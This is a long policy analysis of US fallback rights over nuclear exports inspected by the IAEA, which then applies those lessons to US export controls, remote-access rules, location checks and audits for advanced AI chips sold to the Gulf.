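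The effect on other countries is harder to judge. The Suppliers Group decided in 2011 that its members should sell enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. A country that does not yet have one may qualify with "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA" that the Board has approved. The administration could argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies, but this exception seems intended for countries that are moving toward adopting the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt it for years. The Emirates could use their right to reopen their terms, although they may have little interest in enrichment now that their reactors are running.

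The competition argument is also less certain than Rubio suggests. Russia and China belong to the Suppliers Group too, and neither has yet supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Russia's state company prefers to supply the fuel for the reactors it sells for as long as they run, so it has a commercial reason not to help its customers make their own fuel.

Members of Congress have argued mostly about how much the IAEA could inspect. They have paid much less attention to who would inspect if the IAEA could not, even though the Saudi agreement, like the Indian one, is with a government that has resisted outside inspection.

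#### Status in December 2026

The agreement had not taken effect by early December 2026, but it can after 14 December unless both houses of Congress pass a resolution against it. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle 2026) reported that on 1 December the resolution's sponsors expected a Senate vote within days. Congressional aides expected a close result because a few Republicans had doubts about the deal or the secrecy of the side letters. Even if the resolution passed both houses, Trump could veto it, and aides from both parties doubted there would be enough votes to override him.

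Trump has insisted that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text he sent to Congress contains no such condition. Merkley said that the two governments had not yet exchanged all the documents needed to bring the agreement into force.

The next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers, could still make the deal hard to carry out, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Congress could pass a law setting conditions on exports, as an earlier Congress did for China, though Trump could veto that as well. The deal's entry into force would not commit the United States to supply anything. The IAEA Board would still have to approve the safeguards agreement, and each export of a reactor or fuel would need its own licence.

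## Whether the rights reassured suppliers or weakened the IAEA

The United States kept its fallback rights when it handed inspections to the IAEA, and it asked for some kind of replacement safeguards in several later agreements, so American officials evidently thought such clauses were worth having. Their effect is less clear. They may have reassured the United States and so made it easier for it to stop inspecting. They may have weakened the IAEA by suggesting that its main backer did not fully trust it. Or they may have made little difference because they did not fit the problems that arose.

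### Insurance for Washington

The most direct evidence that the rights reassured suppliers comes from 1976, when American officials told GAO that the rights were important because, at a minimum, they were insurance in case international safeguards failed. GAO thought the rights also gave the United States more influence on international nuclear policy than it would have if it reserved no rights over its exports.

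These statements show what officials thought in 1976, and they may have thought differently in 1963. By 1976 India had tested a nuclear device, and GAO's auditors were asking specifically about the rights. Officials usually offer a good reason when an auditor asks why their government holds a right.

Congress is a better place to look for earlier evidence. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the transfers, and on 29 April 1965 it held a hearing on the Israeli agreement and the IAEA's progress. If the fallback rights had helped win the committee over, we might expect someone to have mentioned them at the hearing.

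The members were more interested in the IAEA itself. Representative Price asked whether its inspection teams balanced East and West, since the inspectors included a Hungarian and a Soviet citizen. Representative William Bates wanted reciprocity and asked which other countries had volunteered reactors to the IAEA, as the United States had done with four of its own. Myron Kratzer, who ran the AEC's international division, admitted that none had, although Washington had asked. The committee's executive director, John Conway, asked what would happen if an inspector found a violation. Charles Thomas of the State Department described the IAEA's whole procedure, up to suspending the country's membership rights, but did not mention that American inspectors might return.

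The fallback rights were probably not an important selling point, though silence about them at one hearing does not prove this. Conway had asked about the IAEA's powers, not those of the United States, and the members may have taken the American rights for granted. But Thomas was defending a small and unproven inspectorate, and he had good reason to mention a fallback if he thought it would persuade anyone.

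The AEC took care to avoid gaps in its own safeguards coverage. The Israeli agreement for cooperation was due to expire on 11 April 1965, but the AEC sent the extension to the committee only on 2 April, too late for the required thirty-day wait. Seaborg told the committee that Israel had promised to treat its American material and reactor as still subject to the agreement in the meantime. The same volume includes notes that the United States exchanged with Brazil about the safeguards provisions of another expired agreement. In Israel's case, the IAEA had not yet taken over, so the AEC was protecting the only safeguards in place. Its concern over a gap of a few weeks makes it plausible that it would not have wanted to cancel its rights permanently.

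Officials in the early 1960s also had a reason to suspend the rights instead of giving them up, and it had little to do with the IAEA's competence. They expected IAEA safeguards to be a temporary measure until the great powers agreed on disarmament. Nobody foresaw that the transfers would lay the groundwork for the IAEA to inspect nearly every country under the NPT.

A harder test of how much the rights reassured Washington is whether it would export without them. It would, and on a large scale. GAO's figures for the end of 1975 allow a rough comparison:

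| Where the American goods were | Share of American-supplied plutonium abroad | Share of American-supplied enriched uranium abroad | American fallback rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom countries | 46 per cent | 44 per cent | None |
| Countries under IAEA safeguards outside the NPT | 28 per cent | 42 per cent | Usually, through transfer agreements |

Washington had political reasons to trust Euratom, so it might not have supplied Taiwan or South Africa on the same terms. But in 1974 it also agreed to send power reactors to Mexico and communist Yugoslavia without keeping any fallback rights. Officials seem to have liked having the rights but been willing to do without them if the supply arrangement made them awkward.

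In the cases that worried them most, officials wanted more than a right to inspect. While negotiating new agreements with Egypt and Israel in 1976, the United States proposed an option to buy back any plutonium that either country made with American reactors or fuel. Some early agreements had contained this option, but later ones had dropped it. A buy-back would have taken the plutonium out of the country, whereas a revived inspection right would only have let Americans check how much there was. The State Department doubted that Congress would fund a buy-back.

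### What other suppliers wanted

Other Western suppliers had different worries. Before the transfers began, the United States had spent years trying to establish a common front among them, including at talks among five governments in London in early 1959. The difficulty was partly commercial. In 1957, for example, France was willing to accept Canadian controls on uranium if Canada sold it for less than uranium without controls, but Canada refused.

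The suppliers also disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. They eventually reached a common position that took account of international opinion, and the IAEA's 1961 rules gave them a single standard. Without it, the United States could hardly have handed over its inspections to the IAEA.

The American fallback rights did nothing to address other suppliers' concerns. They covered only American goods, so they gave Britain no assurance about a British reactor in Japan, or about the inspections a rival exporter was asking its customers to accept. Other suppliers mainly needed every exporter to ask for the same inspections. In April 1965 Seaborg reported that suppliers were discussing whether to put their future exports under IAEA safeguards wherever practicable, and their existing ones as far as possible. Britain was already transferring its inspections to the IAEA. Those steps did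 far more to reassure competitors than a suspended American right could.

Britain and Canada had the same motive as the United States to keep fallback inspection rights over their own goods. If every supplier had done so, a general failure of the IAEA would have brought several national inspectorates back to the same country, each looking only at its own exports. American, British and Canadian teams would all have returned to Japan, for example, and nobody would have been responsible for inspecting the country's whole nuclear program.

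Ozga's doctoral thesis, *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (University of Southampton, 2001), places the suppliers' problem in a longer history. American planners in the 1940s wanted an international authority to manage nuclear energy directly, but governments would not give up that much sovereignty and later settled for national programmes with international inspection. Ozga argues that this made the system widely acceptable but unable to assure everyone, so some governments took their own measures or tried to strengthen it.

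One principle Ozga draws from the 1940s plans is that a control system should provide for states' security if the system fails. Fallback rights are a modest attempt to do that. But they did not satisfy Congress, which passed much stricter export conditions in 1978. Even then, Congress did not insist on an American right to inspect, which suggests it cared more about having some inspectorate than about having an American one.

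### Why the State Department would not define the triggers

The case that the rights could harm the IAEA comes mainly from the State Department's August 1976 reply to GAO, in which it refused to define in advance what would trigger them. It said there were too many possible situations for a list to be useful, and warned that drawing one up could seriously undermine the IAEA's credibility and other governments' full acceptance of its safeguards. The department wanted American effort to go into strengthening the IAEA rather than into "a U.S. preoccupation with how and when to reimpose our bilateral safeguards."

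The State Department did not explain how the damage would occur, but a list of triggers would in effect have listed the ways Washington expected the IAEA to fail. A government reluctant to admit IAEA inspectors could have cited it and asked why it should trust a body that the United States was preparing to replace. A government that meant to cheat could also have learned from the list how far it could go before US inspectors returned.

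The State Department also asked GAO to soften a statement in its draft that the United States was largely responsible for whatever effectiveness and credibility IAEA safeguards had. It made the request because some governments already thought that American influence over the safeguards was too great and worked against their interests. To those governments, a published plan for the United States to take inspections back would have seemed to confirm that the IAEA worked under American supervision. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then the US government's arms control office, asked GAO to say that countries had accepted international monitoring to an extent unique in history. The agencies were proud of that acceptance and did not want to put it at risk.

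This is a good argument against publishing a list but a much weaker one against having the rights. The IAEA had printed the transfer agreements for all its members, so the suspended rights had never been secret. The State Department referred to America's right to reinstate safeguards and did not propose giving it up.

The rights do not seem to have deterred many governments either. GAO's list from the mid-1970s contains 21 transfer agreements, five of them suspended because NPT safeguards had taken their place. The parties included Indonesia, whose deteriorating relations with Washington had worried Senator Gore in 1965, and India, which had objected to international inspectors at Tarapur. Indonesia's agreement took effect in December 1967 and India's in January 1971. By June 1976, 95 countries without nuclear weapons had also agreed in principle to let the IAEA inspect their entire peaceful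 nuclear programmes. The United States was pressing its customers to accept IAEA safeguards throughout this period, so these numbers do not prove that the rights had no deterrent effect, but any such effect was too small to stop the system from spreading.

The rights may also have done some harm by making it easier for a recipient to leave the IAEA. Some governments preferred American inspectors. Price told the 1965 hearing that, according to the Israeli press, Israel objected to IAEA inspection partly because unfriendly officials might embarrass it by naming a series of inspectors whom it would have to refuse. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, replied that the IAEA consulted governments informally before it chose inspectors, so nobody had to object formally.

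If this had not satisfied Israel, it could have given six months' notice and gone back to the American inspectors it had accepted for years. Without the fallback rights, the same notice would have left American fuel uninspected, and Washington would surely have treated that as a crisis. Because the rights existed, Israel could have presented its departure as a change of inspectors. The AEC could have discouraged Israel from leaving by withholding fuel.

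### The duty to support the IAEA

The fallback rights would have conflicted with the American duty under the NPT to support IAEA safeguards if the United States had used them on its own judgment while IAEA inspectors were still working. Some American agreements allowed this, but the inventory wording in the Israel and Iran agreements mostly avoided the problem by leaving it to the IAEA's Board to find that inspectors could not work in a country. If the Board had found that, the United States would have been filling a gap the IAEA had acknowledged, and it is hard to see how that would have undermined the IAEA.

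The NPT also limited what a revived right could achieve. As GAO summarised the treaty, its members may not send nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under international safeguards. American inspections would not have met that condition. If the IAEA had stopped inspecting a power station, American inspectors could have checked the fuel already there in the meantime, but the United States could not have sent more until the IAEA or another international body was applying safeguards.

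American officials expected political repercussions from even threatening to resume inspections, so they had good reason not to mention the rights. This helps to explain why the rights did little damage to the IAEA. It also makes them less useful as leverage, because officials were afraid to threaten to use them.

### GAO's proposal for secret criteria

GAO disagreed that the question was better left alone. It recommended that ERDA and the State Department develop specific criteria for reinstating American safeguards and give Congress a thorough assessment, classified if necessary, of the legal, political and economic aspects.

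Keeping the list secret would have met much of the State Department's concern about credibility, since other governments would not have read it. A secret list would also have reassured the people who had to approve American exports. Congress could have learned whether the executive branch had a plan, which officials would carry it out, and whether the agreement with a given country allowed it.

But secret criteria could not have deterred a recipient that did not know about them or helped other suppliers coordinate their response. They might also have leaked, and a leaked plan to replace the IAEA would probably have caused more trouble than a public one. A classified assessment of this kind would have been useful mainly as preparation.

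The State Department was right that nobody could list every case. But officials could have decided in advance what to do in the clear ones, such as a government shutting out all IAEA inspectors or the Board finding that inspection had become impossible, and left the doubtful ones open. It was harder to decide whether to act when inspections continued but seemed poor, because any criteria would have required information about IAEA inspections that Washington mostly did not have.

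GAO had the better argument on the need for a plan, and the State Department on keeping it out of public view. Their positions were closer than they sound in the exchange.

### Taiwan after 1971

Taiwan was an early test of whether a transfer agreement could survive a political upheaval. The agreement in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/158* covers American supplies under a 1955 agreement for cooperation. The IAEA kept inspecting under the *INFCIRC/158* agreement after expelling Taiwan in 1971. Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, says the island still accepts IAEA inspections under the three-party agreement. The commission says that in 1998 Taiwan also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, earlier than most IAEA members did.

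The American role in the agreement probably made it easier for the IAEA to keep inspecting in Taiwan. GAO noted that Taiwan's expulsion had kept it from concluding an NPT safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The transfer agreement already existed, and the United States, a leading IAEA member, was a party to it. The fallback rights may have helped too. Beijing did not want the IAEA to deal with Taiwan as a state, but if the IAEA had left, American inspectors would have had a claim to take its place. That would have given China a reason not to push the IAEA out, though it is speculation that this affected anyone's decisions.

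The United States itself stopped recognising Taiwan in January 1979. Congress kept the existing agreements in force through the Taiwan Relations Act, so the legal basis for American rights survived. The case suggests that an agreement can outlast a break in relations if both sides want it to, which would answer the question Gore raised about Indonesia in 1965.

The rights were much less useful against Taiwan's own nuclear weapons ambitions. FDD (2021), a Washington policy institute, names Taiwan alongside Iraq, North Korea and Libya as countries that covertly started or advanced nuclear weapons programmes in the 1980s and 1990s despite IAEA safeguards. Taiwan is the only one of the four on GAO's list of transfer agreements. The American rights were designed for cases where the IAEA had stopped inspecting. It had not left Taiwan, so the rights would probably have stayed suspended, and they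 offered little help against a government that was deceiving the inspectors.

The rights were also limited in coverage. The Taiwan research reactor, which Canada had supplied, came under a separate agreement between Taiwan and the IAEA, to which the United States was not a party. That agreement took effect on 13 October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969). American inspectors could have claimed access only because of American material inside the reactor.

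In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, Washington pressed Taiwan to shut the reactor down, and Taiwan did so. Because Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and for fuel for its power stations, American officials did not need a Board finding or a revived inspection right to get the reactor shut down.

### Iran after 1979

The United States lost its influence in Iran with the 1979 revolution, and its legal rights there may have lapsed soon afterward. GAO's list shows that the American agreement for cooperation with Iran was due to end on 26 April 1979, about two and a half months after the revolution. Unless the two governments had extended it, American officials could have relied only on their disputed view that safeguards rights outlive the agreements that create them, which the new Iranian government was unlikely to accept. In November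 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy, which would have had to arrange any inspection, and Washington broke off relations the following April.

The revolution did not clearly trigger the fallback either. Iran's transfer agreement had been dormant since 1974, when its NPT safeguards agreement took over. Iran stayed in the NPT and the IAEA kept its right to inspect, so the conditions for reviving the older arrangements had not been met.

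International pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme came through the IAEA and the United Nations. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that required Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation, suspend uranium enrichment, stop building a heavy-water reactor and ratify the Additional Protocol. Iran did not comply with most of these provisions. In August 2007 it agreed with the IAEA on a plan to resolve outstanding questions, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the question of possible military work stayed open for years. The IAEA's Director General issued a final assessment only in 2015.

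American fallback rights would have added very little in Iran's case, even if they had been fully in force. They would have covered the research reactor that the United States supplied to Tehran in the 1960s and its fuel, but the dispute was about enrichment plants and a heavy-water reactor that Iran had built without American supplies. Iran also defied the Security Council for years, so it is hard to imagine it giving way to a demand from Washington alone.

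Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers contained a different and much stronger fallback. The Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions, but any government in the deal could notify it that Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single government could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

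The 1960s agreements left the decision to the IAEA Board. That could have made the fallback slow or impossible to use, but it would have given the fallback wide authority. The 2015 deal made its fallback easy to use, and the governments that used it then had to argue about whether it was valid.

### What an unused right can show

In 1976, GAO discussed reinstating American safeguards as an open question and cited no case in which the United States had done so. Even if the rights also went unused after that, they could still have had value as insurance.

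It would not follow that the rights had worked, either. They could deter a government from expelling the IAEA only if that government believed American inspectors would come and disliked the prospect. By the mid-1970s it was doubtful that they would come, because the United States had almost stopped inspecting. How much governments disliked the prospect varied from country to country. American inspectors would not have been much of a threat to India in the 1960s, since it had asked for them.

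Comparing countries with and without the rights would not settle whether the rights reassured suppliers or weakened the IAEA. The governments that signed transfer agreements bought from the United States, and many were allies that relied on it for their defence, so they had plenty of reasons to let the IAEA stay regardless of the suspension clause.

A simpler explanation for why the rights might never have been needed is that the agreements did not cover every plant in a country. GAO named six countries without nuclear weapons that had plants not known to be under international safeguards: Argentina, Egypt, India, Israel, Spain and South Africa. All except Egypt also had transfer agreements with the United States and the IAEA. A government in that position had no need to divert American fuel or expel the inspectors counting it, because it could do any weapons work in a plant that nobody was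 entitled to inspect.

Israel is the clearest example. At the 1965 hearing, Bates asked how many reactors it had, and Kratzer told him two. The United States had supplied the one at Nahal Soreq. The other, of about 20 megawatts, was in the Negev Desert, and the agreement for cooperation gave the United States no right to inspect it.

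## What the United States can check or withdraw after selling AI chips abroad

No international body inspects the AI chips that the United States sells abroad. A nuclear supplier could treat its own inspectors as a backup to the IAEA's, but the only inspections of exported chips are those by the US government and any that the buyer's own government carries out. The US government's main tool is the export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence, for which countries and buyers, and on what conditions. These powers are strongest before a chip leaves the country. Recent sales to the Gulf show how much control remains afterwards.

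### The approvals of November 2025

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. The same month, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The department still required licences for exports of these chips to Chinese companies wherever they operated and to countries on its lists of concern, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

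On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, and to Humain, its Saudi rival. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance continuously. It said BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies but did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include visits by American officials or a right to take chips back.

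Licence conditions can be specific. In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register setting terms for certain chip sales to China. It required the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It also capped shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States. The Gulf licences may be stricter or looser.

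### The rule of 10 July 2026

Eight months later, BIS removed the licence requirement for G42, at least for a time. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July. It moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, the countries that get the most generous treatment under American export rules. That move alone would have ended the enforcement of chip licences for the whole country, so the rule keeps a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are approved.

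| Buyer | Licence for advanced chips | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Not needed | No date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not needed | No date |
| Other companies in the UAE | Needed | Depends on the licence |
| Humain and other Saudi companies | Needed | Depends on the licence |

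The government agencies' approval does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, still needs licences, but BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX favourably. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Congress has no vote on who is on the list, although it can block an agreement to sell the same country a reactor.

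The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may buy. It also doesn't require the buyer to report regularly on where the chips are or who is using them, and it gives American officials no right to visit the data centres. This includes the BIS Export Control Officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities. The chips G42 bought under its 2025 licence presumably still carry that licence's conditions, but chips it buys under the July rule come with no licence to which BIS could attach conditions. Under the published rule, American officials have less right to inspect an Emirati data centre than they had to inspect a small research reactor under the 1955 agreements for cooperation.

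Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade. Neither it nor Israel is in Group A:5, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Saudi companies therefore wait longer for chips, but Washington keeps more control over them, because BIS can set new conditions each time a company applies. The nuclear agreement that Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 would let IAEA inspectors visit some sites at a day's notice, but there is no equivalent for Humain's data centres.

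### Whether G42 will become an American company

G42's approval lasts 270 days. Under the list, it ends automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The explanation printed with the rule differs slightly, stating that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Read strictly, the list would end the approval even if they had become American companies, unless BIS gave notice, which it presumably would if it was satisfied.

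Neither passage defines an American company. Export control lawyers quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether incorporating in a US state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. In July, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*). By November, G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but it publicly said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States.

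Requiring G42 to become an American company might give the United States more control than any reporting rule, because American courts and investigators have far more power over American companies than over foreign ones. G42 might refuse for the same reason. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data out of reach of foreign law, and as an American company it would have to comply with US warrants for data it holds anywhere in the world. EnterpriseAM also suggests that Washington may want a stake in the company, or something to bargain with when the approval comes up for renewal. I think bargaining is the most likely explanation, because BIS can renew the approval without getting anything it has asked for.

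### The case for the Gulf sales and the objections

The Commerce Department said the 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance", on the theory that Gulf countries should build their AI industries on American technology. In July it gave more specific reasons, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States, its part in the war against Iran, its investments of over $1 trillion in America, and its own system for stopping the diversion of sensitive goods. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees export controls, called the UAE decision one of the administration's most significant achievements.

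Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in July that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure. The UAE is also the only country in Group A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate such controls. The US government's best answer is that BIS approved particular companies and not the whole country. But two of those companies belong to a group run by a UAE official, and the UAE government would have to investigate them.

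Democrats in Congress also suspect a conflict of interest. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule, according to a CNBC report reposted as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict, and Kessler told a House committee that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. None of this proves that the payments influenced the rule, but the possible conflict matters to anyone relying on American checks, because the same administration decides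 whether G42 has behaved well enough to keep its approval.

### What happens to chips already delivered

The United States can stop new sales quickly. BIS issued the July rule without public notice or comment, and it could presumably take a company off the list the same way. It would not need a vote by an international board or the six months' notice that ended a nuclear transfer agreement.

If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the rule does not require it to return the chips it already has or switch them off. G42 would still need a licence to ship them to another country or pass them to an unapproved company in the UAE, but it could keep using them. A country that cannot refuel its power reactors eventually has to shut them down, whereas a chip needs only electricity. Cutting off supply would hurt G42 gradually, as chips failed and rivals bought newer ones.

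American nuclear agreements also include a right to demand the goods back in some circumstances. The July rule contains nothing like it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip in Abu Dhabi without smuggling it out, by renting it over the internet. BIS previously told companies that renting out computing power did not fall under its export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

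That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between connected data centres.

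The rule also covers chips the buyer has already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre must get permission from BIS before it starts providing this much computing power to such companies. Exporters must warn their customers about this when they ship without a licence. They must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre will not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

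The new control also applies to G42 and Core42, because approvals under the July rule do not override BIS's end-use restrictions. Suppose an American supplier ships 2,000 GB300s to Core42 in January 2027 without a licence, and in March Core42 wants to rent half of them to a Chinese company. Core42 would have to ask BIS first. If Core42 rented them out without asking, BIS would have to find out some other way, perhaps from intelligence or an informant, because the supplier's information about Core42's customers would date from January. BIS could then remove Core42 from the approved list and pursue penalties, but the chips would still be running in Abu Dhabi.

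BIS also says it may restrict imports from a country whose government tolerates evasion, require new chip licences or downgrade the country's export status. For the UAE, a downgrade could mean undoing the July decision.

The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt only if the exporter reports on the shipments. The July rule did not require such reports for the same American companies in the UAE. The November rule also abolished a 2024 scheme that let BIS approve trusted data centres in advance, but kept the UAE's list, which covers named companies in one country.

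The new controls may face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data centre operator could cite that history in court. BIS would probably reply that it is regulating the use of exported chips, as it has long done, and not the rental service itself.

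### How long enforcement can take

BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars it from buying sensitive American technology without a licence. It listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in November 2026, citing a significant risk that the company would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the American inquiry had begun in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list. BIS acted about seventeen months later, only after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

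The IAEA's critics worried that its Board would be slow to act against a member. The United States needed nobody else's agreement to list Megaspeed and still took about two years. The listing stops Megaspeed from buying more chips, but it does not recover the ones it already has.

### Whether the law will require chips to report their location

As of early December 2026, no American law required exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would change that. According to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

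The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed an American company to certify that it still had all its chips and kept them under secure control. Under that draft, Microsoft could have certified the chips in its own data centres in the UAE, much as countries reported on their own nuclear material, but without an inspector to check.

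The act would also allow location checks by "ping". A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip replied to a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, the signal could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must then be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could also cause the delay.

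The chip industry has disputed whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account got some support on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits.

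Another objection is that any tracking feature gives hackers something to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in government backdoor that the Clinton administration promoted. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and hardly anyone adopted it. The worry is reasonable for badly designed firmware, though reporting a location is much less dangerous than unlocking encrypted messages. The objection does not apply to audits.

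Audits are weaker if the owner knows when they are coming. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who admits to having no legal background, rightly criticizes the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. With three weeks' warning, a company that had sold some of its chips could borrow others to fill the racks, and the auditors would catch it only if they checked serial numbers.

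None of these mechanisms would necessarily show who was using a chip. A GB300 in Abu Dhabi would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting it. In June 2026 the act's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed an amendment to the defence bill that would have the government study ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "accessed" a chip, as well as whether anyone had diverted it. For now, American officials depend mainly on data centres to know who their customers are and on exporters to ask about those customers.

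## How a fallback clause for AI chips could work

Suppose an international agency took over the checks that American officials now make on exported AI chips, as the IAEA took over reactor inspections in the 1960s. The United States could give up its own powers to check, keep using them alongside the agency's, or suspend them and recover them if the agency failed. The third option would need a fallback clause.

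Several published proposals contain parts such a clause could use, including chip registers, location checks, and chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. The suspension of American checks, the deadlines, and the choice of who ends the suspension are inferences from the nuclear agreements, as is any other term below without a named source.

The United States would need the clause only if it did not control the inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers three kinds of inspector: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. It favours private inspectors working alongside BIS because BIS is short of staff and money. No accreditation system exists yet, but if BIS set one up, it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and send its own inspectors the next day, which it could not do with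 an international agency.

### The rights that Washington would suspend

In 1963 the United States already had broad inspection rights in Japan that it could suspend. Under the July 2026 rule it has no published right to visit an Emirati data centre that buys chips without a licence. If an agency took over inspections there and later withdrew, the United States would have no suspended right to restore.

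The two governments in a chip deal would therefore have to create the American inspection rights first, in an agreement between them. A condition in an export licence would be weaker, because it binds the company that buys the chips and not the government that issues visas to inspectors. The rights should also stay attached to the chips after the agreement expires, since the United States was never sure which of its nuclear rights survived when an agreement for cooperation expired.

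It makes sense to write these rights before an agency exists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of arms control's lessons for AI governance, recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

The American rights should lapse only for what the agency's checks cover. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten kinds of check, and the five below show how much they differ.

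| Check | What the inspector learns | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | High | Slow and costly, and the owner can stage equipment |
| Video from fixed cameras | Which chips are in the building | Medium | The owner can substitute synthetic video |
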